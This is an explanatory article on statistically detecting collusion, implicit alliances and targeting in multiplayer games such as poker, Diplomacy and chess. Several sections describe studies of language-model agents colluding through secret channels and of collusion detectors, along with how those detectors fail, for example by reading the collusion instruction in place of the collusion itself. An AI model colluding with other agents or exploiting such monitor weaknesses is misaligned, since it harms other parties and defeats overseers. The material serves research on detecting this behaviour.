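# Detecting collusion and targeting among agents in multiplayer games

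## Collusion, implicit alliances and targeting in games of three or more players

Collusion in a game means two or more players acting to benefit each other at another player's expense. Poker rooms forbid it, auctioneers disapprove of it, and in financial markets it can be a crime, but some board games openly encourage it. It is hard to police because colluders need not break any rule of play. Each bet, bid or attack can be legal on its own and cause harm only in combination with a partner's. Unless someone intercepts a message, the record of play is usually the only evidence. The problem also arises with computer players, first with poker programs and more recently with language models that play or bargain against one another.

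A related pattern is targeting, which means harming one player more often than the state of the game explains. A player with a grudge can do this alone. When two players target the same victim and spare each other, an alliance is one of several possible explanations.

### What a third player changes

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs (chips, points, a win) always add up to the same total; if the total is zero, the game is zero-sum. When there are only two players, neither can help the other without losing the same amount, but with three or more, a move can take from one rival and give to another.

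*Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create a Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agent* (Abou Risk, 2009) gives a small example. Three players, Arnold, Brenda and Charles, each stake one unit and choose heads or tails. If all three agree, they take back their stakes. If one differs from the other two, that player loses the stake and the other two split it. Normally they choose in secret, but suppose they choose openly, one after another. Arnold has shown heads, Charles has shown tails, and Brenda goes last. She wins half a unit either way, so her own payoff gives her no reason to prefer heads or tails. If she shows heads, Arnold also wins half a unit and Charles loses one. If she shows tails, Charles wins half a unit and Arnold loses one.

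Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but some of the players can still gain together at the others' expense. To measure how often such a group has trouble forming, they generated 1,000 random symmetric games for three players with two actions each. They fixed one player's behaviour and checked whether the other two faced a social dilemma, in which both do better by cooperating but greed or fear gives each a reason not to. In 54% of the games, at least one fixed behaviour produced such a dilemma.

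Simple learning programs also played the penny game, under the name Matching and with payoffs rescaled to sum to one. If one player always makes the same choice, the other two can get half the prize each by both choosing the opposite side. Unless the learners started at that solution, they drifted into copying the fixed player, which gave all three players a third each. So an alliance can benefit its members and still not arise by itself. But this result comes from toy games and one family of learning methods, so it is weak grounds for treating every alliance between learning programs as deliberate.

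### Agents, seats, policies and equilibria

An *agent* is a player with a lasting identity, such as a person, a program or a model. A *seat* is a position in the game, such as first to act, or White in chess, and an agent can sit in any seat. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has seen. The rule may involve chance, as when a poker player bluffs one time in ten. Two copies of the same program are two agents with the same policy.

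A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Formally, a set of policies σ is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy σᵢ′, where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and σ₋ᵢ is the other players' policies.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe because it guarantees its value against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold with three players, as the penny game shows. If everyone tosses a fair coin, the game is in equilibrium and each player expects to break even. If Arnold and Brenda instead always show heads while Charles keeps tossing, he is the odd one out half the time, so he loses half a unit per round on average and they gain a quarter each. As Abou Risk observes, this happens whatever the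 two rivals intend, whether they have a pact or both simply like heads.

### Five things that look alike in a game record

The plainest form of collusion is an **explicit agreement**, as when two poker players arrange to split their winnings and then squeeze a third player between them by raising and re-raising whenever one of them holds a strong hand. In business, the equivalents are secret meetings and written agreements. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) uses the term *tacit* collusion for firms that cooperate by watching and matching each other's moves without communicating directly.

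In a game, this second kind of conduct is an **implicit alliance**, which is collusion without any message or prior agreement. Abou Risk describes an accepted example in poker. Late in a tournament, a player with few chips bets everything. Several opponents call, then check (decline to bet) for the rest of the hand, because the more of them stay in, the more likely one is to knock that player out, which benefits all the survivors. No one has to propose this, since every experienced player knows the practice. The boundary is blurred here because each participant also has a selfish reason to join in.

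Players with shared habits can look like allies even when they aren't cooperating. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, built poker programs called "accidental colluders" to test this. One version always plays as if in partnership with the player to its right, and another with the player to its left. They represent weak players whose mistakes happen to help a neighbour. On one of the paper's two measures of suspicion, a pair of these programs scored higher than either pair of real colluders.

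A **self-interested move can also happen to help a rival**. Poker players know this from Morton's theorem, which comes from a newsgroup post by Morton (1997), *Going Too Far & Implicit Collusion*. The theorem holds that a player facing several opponents in a hand can gain when one of them makes a *correct* decision.

In the standard example, one card is still to come. Arnold has the best hand, a pair of kings. Nine of the 42 remaining cards would give Brenda a flush, and four others would put Charles ahead. The pot holds P bets. Arnold bets one more, Brenda calls, and Charles must call or fold. For simplicity, the example assumes that all three players know each other's cards and that no betting follows.

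- If Charles calls, he wins P + 2 bets with probability 4/42 and loses one bet with probability 38/42. Calling pays only if P is above 7.5.
- Arnold expects to collect 33/42 of a pot of P + 2 if Charles folds, and 29/42 of a pot of P + 3 if he calls. Once P is above 5.25, Arnold is better off when Charles folds.

When P is between 5.25 and 7.5, Charles's best play is to fold, which also helps Arnold. At P = 6, folding instead of calling saves Charles 6/42 of a bet, gives Arnold 3/42 and costs Brenda 9/42. A tally of who helped whom would show Charles moving money from Brenda to Arnold, even though he was only playing well. In poker, "implicit collusion" often refers to the opposite choice, in which Charles wrongly calls. He loses by calling, but he and Brenda *together* gain 3/42 at Arnold's expense, just as if they had planned to share the profits.

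**Kingmaking** occurs when a player who can no longer win decides which of the others will. For example, three gladiators have strengths 3, 4 and 5, and the one whose turn it is must attack another. The weaker fighter dies, and the stronger loses strength equal to the victim's. The survivor of the first fight has at most 2 points left, so the bystander, who has at least 3, wins the second. The first mover therefore always loses, but its choice of target determines the winner. If the gladiator of strength 5 moves first and attacks the one of strength 3, the one of strength 4 wins. If it attacks the one of strength 4, the one of strength 3 wins.

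If only winning counts, payoffs can't explain that choice. If second place also earns a prize, gladiator 4 should attack 3, because it would then survive the first fight and come second, whereas it would die at once if it attacked 5. Gladiators 3 and 5 finish in the same place whichever opponent they attack, so they can still favour one over the other. Three-player Kuhn poker, which uses a four-card deck, also has situations where a player can help one opponent over another without changing its own result. To reduce the risk of collusion, the international chess federation recommends pairings that keep players from the same national federation apart in the last rounds, and in its Candidates Tournament it requires them to meet in the first rounds. One act of kingmaking is weak evidence of collusion, since somebody had to win, but it is more suspicious when the same agent keeps benefiting.

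### Two definitions of collusion

Mazrooei and colleagues define collusion as two or more parties deliberately cooperating to the detriment of others. They distinguish it from cheating, which means using actions or information that the game's structure does not allow. Two poker players who show each other their private cards are cheating. A player who raises whenever a partner does, regardless of their own cards, is colluding without cheating, because any player may raise. The doubled raise drives others out of the hand and wins the pair more pots.

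Under this definition, an investigator has to establish both harm to the other players and deliberate cooperation. Game records can show harm directly, but intention has to be inferred from them, and the accidental colluders show how that inference can fail. The paper's method therefore ranks pairs by suspicion so that human investigators know where to look first, without giving a verdict on any particular pair.

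Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, dropped intention altogether, along with secret agreement, on the grounds that the harm is the same without them and that artificial systems may not have intentions. Their definition compares two joint policies, that is, two complete descriptions of how everybody plays. Call them π, the baseline, and π′. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, with no overlap, such that

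- every colluder's expected payoff is higher under π′ than under π, and
- every victim's expected payoff is lower under π′ than under π.

It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria.

In the penny game, the baseline is three players who each toss a fair coin. If Arnold and Brenda always show heads while Charles keeps tossing, their play is weakly collusive, since they gain a quarter each and he loses a half. It is not strongly collusive, because Charles could stop his losses by showing heads too. Neither label depends on whether Arnold and Brenda have ever met, so shared habits can count as collusion under these definitions, whereas Mazrooei and colleagues would call them accidental.

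An investigator who tests for collusion against a baseline does not have to infer the players' intentions, but does have to justify the baseline, because a strange one gives counterintuitive results. In Odd One Out, another game from Hughes and colleagues, a player who chooses differently from the other two takes the whole prize, and if all three choose the same, they share it. In one equilibrium, Arnold and Brenda always choose heads and Charles always chooses tails, so Charles wins every round and neither opponent can do better by switching alone. In another, all three toss fair coins and each wins a third of the prize on average. If the first equilibrium is the baseline, the second meets every condition for strong collusion against Charles, though most people would call it fair play.

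An experiment can be designed to include a baseline. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) compared how language models fared in the same games with and without an offer of secret help, such as a private channel between two players. They tested only for weak collusion, because language models may not play equilibrium strategies and checking whether they do would have required a separate analysis. Records from a live game don't include a baseline, so the investigator has to construct one.

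Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, which introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting collusion from the internal states of language models. They argue that the payoff-based definition assumes exactly known utilities, and that it is unclear whether language models have coherent utilities at all. The equilibrium condition has the same problem. They instead define collusion in terms of actions. Agents collude when their communication, which can include observing one another's past actions, leads them to do something that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, classes as harmful. Ideally, one would remove the communication and see whether the harmful action disappeared. Monitors cannot always rerun events, so the paper relies on a correlation between the two instead.

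The objection is strongest in open-ended work, which has no score. In a game with written scoring, everyone can see the payoffs, and a player can lose points to an alliance whatever the allies intended. But the score is only a guide to motive. For example, Gladiator 4 looks biased or sensible depending on whether second place is worth anything to him.

### The null hypothesis of independent play

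A test for collusion must compare the record of play with a baseline of innocent behaviour. The baseline here is *independent play*, in which each agent pursues its own payoff and treats its rivals by the same rules, regardless of their identities. An independent agent may still treat rivals differently because of their positions or playing styles. For example, it may attack the leader every time, or bluff most against an opponent who folds too easily. If two rivals exchanged both positions and playing styles, the agent's treatment of them should be exchanged as well.

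Evidence against independent play does not by itself show collusion, because one player's grudge against another also violates independence. Any group of two or more players could be colluding, and ten players can form 1,013 such groups. To narrow down the possibilities, investigators use several kinds of evidence: counts of attacks, statistical tests for coordinated action, estimates of how much payoff players pass to one another and how much the giver loses by each favour, matches replayed with seats or partners swapped, trials with copies of a single policy, and, for language models, their messages and internal states.

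## Setting up matches, records and known test cases

An investigator can study games that people or programs have already played, or arrange new matches. Existing games show how agents behave when they have something at stake, but the players chose their own tables and opponents. In an arranged match, the investigator chooses who plays whom, can log everything, and can include players already known to collude.

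### What a record must hold

Mazrooei and colleagues describe a single game, which they call an episode, with three items: the agents who took part, the seat each one occupied, and the full history of play, including chance events such as dealt cards. In poker, everything else about the game follows from these items and the rules. Records of other games, or of games in which players can talk, need more items.

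| What to record | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Which agent sat in which seat | Following an agent from game to game; the seat-swap test, which checks whether favouritism follows the agent or the seat |
| Every action in order, with chance events | Tests for coordinated action; crediting a change in payoff to the player who caused it |
| Hidden information, revealed afterwards, and who knew it at the time | Judging whether a move served the player's own interest |
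| The options open at each decision | Counts of attacks, which mean little without the number of chances to attack |
| Messages, with sender, recipients and time | Telling an explicit agreement from an implicit alliance |
| Final payoffs, and what each finishing place is worth | Measuring harm to the victim and the cost of a favour to the giver |

Poker results are easy to misread without seat numbers, because acting last is a big advantage. In *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (2012), the thesis behind the 2013 paper, Mazrooei ran a million hands between three honest programs in fixed seats. The player in the last seat won 276 mbb (thousandths of a big blind, a compulsory opening bet) per hand, while the first lost 95 and the second 182. When the first two colluded, the third still won 260, so an analyst without seat numbers would mistake the victim for the beneficiary.

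Standard formats do not guarantee that a record contains enough information to track each agent. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (Kim, 2023) proposes the Poker Hand History format, which requires the forced bets, each player's starting chips and the ordered actions, but leaves players' names optional. A valid file can therefore be useless for tracking an agent. Even a name is not enough to track a program, since a new version or a changed prompt may mean a new policy.

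The format marks unknown cards with question marks. In Kim's sample hand, from a 2019 tournament, the cards of the two players who folded are marked this way. An investigator would most like to see those cards, because folding a strong hand is one way to avoid winning chips from a partner. The site running an online game has every player's cards. It should also record which cards each player could see, since a fold that looks absurd when all the cards are known may have been sensible given what the player knew.

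A program can work out a poker player's legal options from the rules, the bets and the chips, but in a game of armies on a map, someone has to log which rivals were within each player's reach.

The British Gambling Commission's *RTS 11*, a technical standard for online games between players, requires operators to keep records for investigating collusion. Its guidance suggests recording who played at which tables, what each account won and lost, and how each game was played, bet by bet. It mentions chat history only as evidence to keep when an investigation ends with a closed account. A researcher also needs messages from games without collusion, for comparison.

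### Why every combination should meet

If Arnold and Brenda both do well at tables with Charles, they may be allies, or Charles may play badly. To find out which, the organiser has to seat Arnold and Brenda separately with Charles and another player, and seat them together with players other than Charles.

In *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, Abou Risk and Szafron (2010) ranked seven poker programs by playing them at every possible table of three. N agents can form N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 such tables, which gives 35 for seven programs. They played 1.2 million hands at each table, rotating through all six seat orders. PR2 came first, winning 530 mbb per hand on average, but much of that came from three crude opponents, one of which always raised. Against the two other strongest programs, PR2 lost 98 mbb per hand, so an agent's profit against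 one group of opponents is poor evidence of how it will do against another.

The organisers of the 2009 Computer Poker Competition did not score tables that had two programs from the same team. Two teams had entered two programs each and three had entered one, so this rule excluded 10 of the 35 tables. The rule is a sensible precaution in a contest, but anyone looking for collusion would want to start with the excluded tables.

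With 100 agents there are 161,700 possible tables of three, so an organiser would have to draw tables at random. The Gambling Commission's guidance treats players who often share a table as worth investigating, but friends also like to play together. When the organiser assigns the seats at random, sharing a table isn't evidence of collusion or friendship, so any favouritism has to be detected from how the agents play.

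### Fixing the hypothesis and the threshold first

The claim "some pair here looks odd" almost never fails, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag four or five of 91 innocent pairs on average. The investigator should instead test a specific hypothesis that can fail, such as "Arnold and Brenda spare each other more than they spare Charles". Before the matches start, the investigator should write down which pairs are under suspicion, what the measure is, how many games to play and what score will count as evidence. If the suspicion came from the records themselves, as it often does, those games cannot also serve as the test, and the pair has to play new ones.

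A detector's alarm threshold should be set using games without collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested detectors on committees of language models and allowed at most 1% of the non-colluding groups to trigger an alarm. They had 1,900 such groups, so the threshold depended on 19 false alarms. For a limit of 0.1%, they enlarged the set to 3,894 groups, but that threshold still depended on only four false alarms.

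The baseline also needs to be fixed in advance. Many methods rely on a value function, which estimates how much the player in each seat will win on average from a given point in the game. Analysts use it to subtract luck. If Arnold receives two aces, for example, they subtract roughly what the aces were worth from his result. This correction is right on average for any value function, provided that nobody chose the function by looking at the results.

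Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed what can go wrong when analysts tune a value function on the same hands they use it to evaluate. Their data were 10,000 hands between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. One tuned function made all 14 players winners by more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With others, they could "prove" for every player, with overwhelming statistical significance, both that the player won and that the player lost. They could set the function's value separately for every situation in the data, which is far more freedom than an honest analyst would want, and they know of no published study that went wrong this way. But an investigator who tries three or four baselines and keeps the one that incriminates Arnold is doing the same thing on a smaller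 scale.

### Building players who collude

Testing a detector requires games in which it is already known which agents, if any, colluded. Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable collection of human games with identified colluders, so they built a *planted colluder*, an agent made to collude so that they could test the detector.

Their method changes what the agent wants. If z is a finished game and uᵢ(z) is player i's payoff, a colluder in seat i with a partner in seat j receives

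ûᵢ(z) = uᵢ(z) + λuⱼ(z).

The weight λ sets how much a player values its partner's winnings. At λ = 0 the player values only its own winnings, and at λ = 1 it values its partner's equally.

In Morton's example, with six bets in the pot, Charles's wrong call costs him 6/42 of a bet and gives Brenda 9/42. If Charles colludes with Brenda and weights her winnings by λ, the call is worth (−6 + 9λ)/42 of a bet to him, which is positive when λ exceeds 2/3. He therefore folds at λ = 0.5, as an honest player would, but calls at λ = 0.9.

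The researchers then trained programs on the altered payoffs with counterfactual regret minimization, a method in which programs play each other many times and shift towards the actions that would have earned higher payoffs. The training included no examples of collusion, and the partners could not see each other's cards. The game was a short form of Texas hold'em for three players, with two private cards each, three shared cards, and one round of betting before the shared cards appear and another after.

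Mazrooei's thesis gives the pair's joint winnings against one honest player, averaged over the seats:

| λ | Joint winnings (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.7 |
| 0.99 | 53.1 |
| 0.999 | 52.7 |

The 2013 paper also reports 0.9 as the best value, but gives the advantage as 53.08 mbb, which is the thesis's figure for 0.99. The calculations below use 53.08. Mazrooei explains that λ is kept below 1 because, once the third player has folded, partners who value each other's chips as much as their own have no reason to care which of them wins, so they act at random.

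The formula can also describe a grudge. Suppose player i has no partner but wants player k to lose, and maximises uᵢ − μuₖ. In a three-player zero-sum game uₖ = −(uᵢ + uⱼ), so this equals (1 + μ)uᵢ + μuⱼ. Dividing by 1 + μ doesn't change any decision and gives uᵢ + λuⱼ, with λ = μ/(1 + μ). A colluder with λ = 0.9 has the same preferences as a player who cares nine times as much about the victim's losses as about its own gains. With three players, no test can tell whether an agent is favouring a partner or spiting the third player, so the game needs at least four players to plant grudges and friendships that differ.

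In studies of language models, researchers usually instruct some agents to collude. Rose and colleagues randomly chose the colluders in each group, gave them a private channel for planning, and ran control groups with no colluders. To check whether the chosen agents had colluded, they had another model read the transcripts and separately tested whether all of those agents had voted for the assigned option.

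### A population of fourteen poker players

Collusion is easy to detect when all the honest players are competent, so Mazrooei and colleagues built seven types of player, each in a strong and a weak version. Once the shared cards were dealt, the strong version sorted its hands into 3,700 groups and the weak one into 25, so the weak players had to treat very different hands alike. Every combination of three agents played a million hands, for a total of 364 million hands across 364 tables. The last two columns give average winnings in mbb per hand.

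| Type | How it plays | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluder A | Colludes if B is at the table, otherwise plays normally | +36.6 | −11.5 |
| Colluder B | The same, with A | +36.1 | −11.9 |
| Defender | Plays defensively if a colluding pair is present, otherwise normally | +32.4 | −14.7 |
| Non-colluder | Always plays normally | +32.1 | −14.8 |
| Paranoid | Always plays defensively | +20.1 | −16.9 |
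| Accidental, left | Always favours the seat to its left | +3.5 | −28.7 |
| Accidental, right | Always favours the seat to its right | −10.7 | −51.8 |

The strong colluders top the list, but high winnings alone are not enough to identify them. They beat the strong non-colluder by only 4.0 to 4.6 mbb, and an honest player with slightly more skill could do the same. The margin is small because each agent played at 78 tables and met its partner at only 12. If collusion gains a pair 53.08 mbb, or 26.5 each, at the 12 tables they share, each partner's average gain over all 78 tables is about 4.1 mbb.

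Profit is even less useful for detecting the weak colluders. They lost about 11.5 and 11.9 mbb per hand, less than the weak non-colluder's 14.8 but more than every strong player in the population, so a screen for suspicious winnings would miss them.

Winnings at shared tables are more informative. Mazrooei's thesis reports that the weak colluders together won 24.0 mbb per hand when they sat at the same table, whereas the weak defender and weak non-colluder together lost 14.2. But the weak colluders ranked only eleventh of the 91 pairs, behind the strong colluders and nine pairs of strong players who were not colluding with each other. Any ranking by winnings mixes skill with collusion, so the researchers went on to measure how each player's actions affected the others.

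Some planted colluders fail at colluding. In a second population, Mazrooei gave the weak players only two groups of starting hands, roughly "good" and "bad". The weak colluders then lost 19.0 mbb per hand together and did not stand out on any of the detection scores. It would be unfair to count this as a failure of the detector, since the pair had gained nothing for it to detect. The organiser should check that planted colluders profit before using them to grade detectors.

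### How many games are enough

Luck in poker is large compared with the gain from collusion, so a short match proves little. Suppose three equally skilled players rotate seats. If all are honest, each expects to break even. If two collude, the third expects to lose δ = 53.08 mbb per hand. The thesis gives standard deviations of about 2,500 to 3,000 mbb per hand for an honest player, depending on the seat, so take σ = 2,800. The number of hands needed is

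n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)² = (2.80 × 2,800/53.08)² ≈ 21,800.

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is real. Detecting a loss half as large would take four times as many hands. If the investigator looked only at a colluder's overall profit, where the effect shrinks to about 4.1 mbb, the investigator would need 3.7 million hands by the same formula.

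This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the players are equally good and that the investigator already suspects the right pair. Searching all 91 pairs requires a stricter threshold, which raises the figure to about 51,000 hands for each pair. Mazrooei and colleagues estimated that their method needed about 90,000 hands per table to rank the strong colluders reliably, and it still worked in a trial with 100,000. They point out that online professionals often play over 400,000 hands a year, though they spread those hands over many opponents.

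Removing luck from the results greatly reduces the amount of play needed, because n grows with the square of σ. *AIVAT* (2016), by Burch, Schmid and colleagues, introduced a method that cut the standard deviation to a third, so only about a tenth of the data was needed. Kim and Sandholm's figures for the Pluribus match show a similar saving. Over 10,000 hands, the standard error of the program's average winnings was 88 mbb from the raw results and 25 mbb with AIVAT. In that noisier game, where players may bet any amount, detecting an effect of 53.08 mbb would take about 215,000 hands from raw results and 17,000 with AIVAT.

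The saving depends on knowing how likely the program was to choose each action. Kim and Sandholm did not have those probabilities for Pluribus, and an older method that corrects only for the cards lowered the standard error only to 85. So the record should include the probability of each action whenever a player is a program that can supply it.

All these figures also rely on one hand not affecting the next. If players learn or bear grudges, a thousand hands in one long match provide less evidence than a thousand hands from separate matches.

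### When the detector learns the plant

Good results on planted colluders may not carry over to other colluders. Mazrooei and colleagues did not train their detector on examples of collusion, so it could not have memorised their colluders. But they built those colluders to raise the pair's joint payoff, and one of their two scores measures how much the pair's actions raise that payoff. Success on such cases shows that the measurement works, but it gives less assurance about partners who collude rarely, repay favours weeks later, or accept a loss to ruin one opponent.

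Mohsin and Rahman found a worse problem with detectors that learn from labelled examples. In earlier tests with language models, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a detector could score perfectly by spotting the instruction. In the first version of their own benchmark, a detector that reads a model's internal activity separated colluders from honest agents perfectly, but it also flagged a "colluder" with no partners every time.

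The researchers added agents that received the same instruction, plus a note saying the agents had decided to refuse. They measured each detector by the probability that it gives a random colluder a higher score than a random refuser, where guessing would give 0.5. A detector trained by a published recipe got 0.46. A better one, whose training examples included refusers, got 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's context and rescored the same public messages.

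Before repeating this on another task and with two other models, they published a criterion for replication that required the score to start at 0.90 or above and fall to 0.75 or below. The score fell to 0.746 on the new task and to 0.774 and 0.797 with the other models, so they reported one replication and two partial ones. If they had chosen the cut-off after seeing the results, 0.80 would have looked just as reasonable, and they would have reported three replications.

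Their other controls would suit most games. Some agents received a private channel and an honest reason to coordinate. Like the accidental colluders in poker, these agents can look guilty without a pact. The researchers wrote every instruction in five wordings and tested detectors only on wordings absent from the training data. They also counted failed attempts, because all the colluders voted for the target in only 412 of 1,000 planted groups. If a test keeps only the successful groups, a rule that looks for votes for the target is nearly perfect when scored after the vote but finds nothing before it.

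In another set of games, the researchers gave all the potential colluders the same invitation and told them the decision was theirs. They counted 1,802 agents that joined and 560 that refused. Since both groups had read the same words, a detector could not separate them by looking for the invitation. However, because the agents chose whether to join, joiners and refusers may also differ in ways unrelated to collusion, such as the scenario they faced.

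## Counting whom each player attacks and spares

The simplest evidence of an alliance or a grudge is a count of who attacks whom. An attack is any move that harms one chosen rival, such as invading a province, challenging a bluff or freezing an opponent for several turns. Raw counts are misleading because players attack the rivals they can reach and have reason to fear. The counts need to be compared with how often an unbiased player would have attacked each rival in the same positions, which is harder to work out.

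### The targeting matrix

A targeting matrix has a row for each attacker and a column for each rival. To fill it in, an investigator takes these steps:

1. Count each agent's attacks on each rival.
2. Count the opportunities, meaning the decisions at which that rival was in reach, and divide the attacks by them.
3. Use other players' behaviour in similar situations to estimate the probability of attacking each rival at each decision. The sum of these probabilities is the expected count.
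4. Divide the actual count by the expected count. A result near 1 fits independent play, a low one suggests sparing, and a high one suggests targeting.

Suppose Arnold attacks 120 times, always with Brenda, Charles and Diana in reach. He hits Brenda 16 times and the other two 52 times each. An even split would be 40 each. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected count:

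χ² = (16 − 40)²/40 + (52 − 40)²/40 + (52 − 40)²/40 = 14.4 + 3.6 + 3.6 = 21.6.

There are two degrees of freedom, since any two of the counts determine the third. If Arnold picked his targets evenly at random, a value this high would turn up about once in 49,000 trials, so he seems to be protecting Brenda.

But Brenda was in last place at 110 of those decisions, and the rest of the field attacks a last-placed rival only 10% of the time and the other two 45% each. An unbiased player would therefore have hit her about 110 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.45 = 15.5 times. If Charles and Diana were each last at five of the other ten decisions, the full comparison is:

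| Rival | Arnold's attacks | Even split | Expected from the field | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brenda | 16 | 40 | 15.5 | 1.03 |
| Charles | 52 | 40 | 52.25 | 1.00 |
| Diana | 52 | 40 | 52.25 | 1.00 |

The adjustment removes the suspicion here, but in other cases it can create suspicion. If Arnold had attacked each rival exactly 40 times, the even-split test would have found nothing, but he would have attacked Brenda 24.5 times more than expected after the adjustment. The standard deviation of the number of attacks on her is about 3.5, so that would be strong evidence of a grudge.

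The field's rates should come from players who are not under suspicion, or a truce between Arnold and Brenda would be counted as part of the norm. The rates are also uncertain. If the 10% came from only 200 decisions, its standard error would be 2.1 percentage points, which would add an uncertainty of 2.3 attacks to Brenda's expected count.

The test also assumes that the 120 attacks were separate choices. If Arnold picks a target and then hits it four times in a row, he has made only 30 choices, and the even-split statistic shrinks from 21.6 to 5.4, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. Treating a whole game as the unit is safer, for example by recalculating the matrix on many random resamples of the games.

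### Why an unbiased player is selective

**Reachability** matters most in games played on a map. In Diplomacy, seven European powers fight over 34 supply centres. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) collected more than 150,000 games between people. When Turkey won, Austria survived to the end in 9% of games and England in 78%. Turkey starts close to Austria and far from England, so in almost any set of games, raw counts would make Turkey appear to target Austria and spare England.

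A high or low **rank** can attract attacks, since players may gang up on the leader to stop a win, or finish off the weakest player if the rules reward it. Decisions by a player who can no longer win need separate treatment because of the kingmaking problem. **Threat** is different from rank, since a neighbour in third place with a large army may be more dangerous than a distant leader. The investigator should measure threat from the position before the move. **Turn order** may limit the choice of target, or make it risky to attack whoever moves next.

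**Retaliation** is the hardest of these factors to adjust for. Most players hit back, so an attack on someone who has just attacked is weak evidence of a grudge. But if Arnold and Brenda have a truce, neither gives the other anything to avenge, and an analyst who adjusts for retaliation may mistake the truce for the normal behaviour of players who haven't been provoked. The first attacks of each game are useful because there is nothing yet to avenge, provided the players don't remember earlier games. For later attacks, the analyst can report the results both with and without the adjustment.

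### Adjusting for several factors at once

Sorting decisions into groups works for one or two factors, but with five of them most groups would be nearly empty. A conditional choice model, also known as a conditional logit, gives every rival in reach a weight and makes the probability of an attack proportional to it. For attacker i and rival j,

wᵢⱼ = exp(β₁·last place + β₂·threat + β₃·retaliation + β₄·moves next + θᵢⱼ),

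P(i attacks j) = wᵢⱼ / (sum of the weights of all rivals in reach).

The β terms, which are the same for every agent, describe how agents respond to each factor. θᵢⱼ is agent i's tendency to attack agent j in particular, beyond what these factors explain. If agents play independently, it is zero for every pair, apart from chance and whatever the model leaves out. The model has no coefficient for reachability because the sum includes only rivals within reach.

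In the example, last place is the only factor that affects whom players attack. The field attacks a last-placed rival 10/45 as often as any other rival, so β₁ = ln(10/45) = −1.50. With Diana out of reach, the model predicts that a last-placed Brenda would receive 0.22/1.22, or 18%, of the attacks. The model assumes a fixed ratio between weights, which may be wrong, so the analyst can check the prediction against real decisions with only two rivals in reach.

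Fitting Arnold's 16 attacks on Brenda, with Charles and Diana as the reference, gives θ of about 0.04 with a standard error of 0.28. His estimated odds of attacking her are therefore about 1.04 times the field's, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.8. Without the adjustment, the estimate would have been 0.31 times the field's. With it, there is no longer evidence of an alliance, though a mild one is still possible.

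The same formula appears in game-playing programs. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes a rule that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the action's expected reward and λ controls how strongly the player favours the best action. An investigator with a good value function could use the expected reward of each attack in place of the list of factors.

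A neural network can predict players' moves in a complicated game. Paquette and colleagues trained one on human games, and it predicted 61.3% of the orders people gave to individual units. When given the board but not the previous turn's orders, it still predicted 60.3%. The position therefore accounts for most of what the network can predict, though the position also reflects past alliances. Such a network learns the habits of the players in its training games, so if many of them formed alliances, it will predict allied behavior as part of normal play.

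### Counting restraint

The 120 attacks leave out every decision at which Arnold attacked nobody. Suppose that on 60 other turns only Brenda was in reach, and he attacked her five times, where the field would have attacked her about 30 times. A matrix built only from attacks would miss this gap. Adding "attack nobody" to the options in the choice model fixes this. It also helps to show whether Arnold is sparing Brenda or targeting Charles and Diana, which look identical when the model includes only whom he attacks.

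Restraint can be mutual, as when two chess players agree to a draw. In a tournament where everyone plays everyone, a quick draw gives each player half a point and saves their energy for other opponents. In 1952, five Soviet players met one another at the Saltsjöbaden Interzonal, a qualifying event for the world championship, and drew all ten games. According to the chess-history blog that published *Calculating Collusion* (2010), only one of the ten lasted more than 22 moves. The five took all the qualifying places, the last of them on a tiebreak.

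The strength of this evidence depends on how often such players would normally draw. If they normally drew 50% of their games, all ten games would be draws in about 0.1% of tournaments. If they drew 70%, this would happen in about 3%. The tournament is also famous because it looked suspicious, so it is more useful for suggesting a hypothesis than for testing it.

Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, studied a much larger set of games from 1940 to 1978, including international qualifying events and Soviet national championships. The championships serve as a comparison because Soviet players had no foreigners to keep out of them. The results were inconsistent with ordinary competition among the Soviets and consistent with deliberate draws. Soviet players also swept five Candidates tournaments, which chose the challenger for the world title. In simulations, Moul and Nye estimated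 the probability of that sweep at 60% with collusion and 25% without. The sweep alone therefore favours collusion by only 2.4 to 1, so most of the evidence has to come from the draws.

*Calculating Collusion* criticizes the ratings in a 2006 version of the study, which had put the first figure at 75%. Soviet and Western players seldom met, so nobody could properly align the two groups' ratings. Samuel Reshevsky of the United States ranked above Vasily Smyslov going into the 1953 Candidates tournament, although Smyslov had won four of their post-war games, drawn nine and lost none. If Reshevsky's rating was too high, the simulation exaggerated his chances in a fair tournament. This is a serious problem for the simulated sweeps, but it matters less for a comparison of Soviet players' draws at home and abroad, because both opponents come from the same group.

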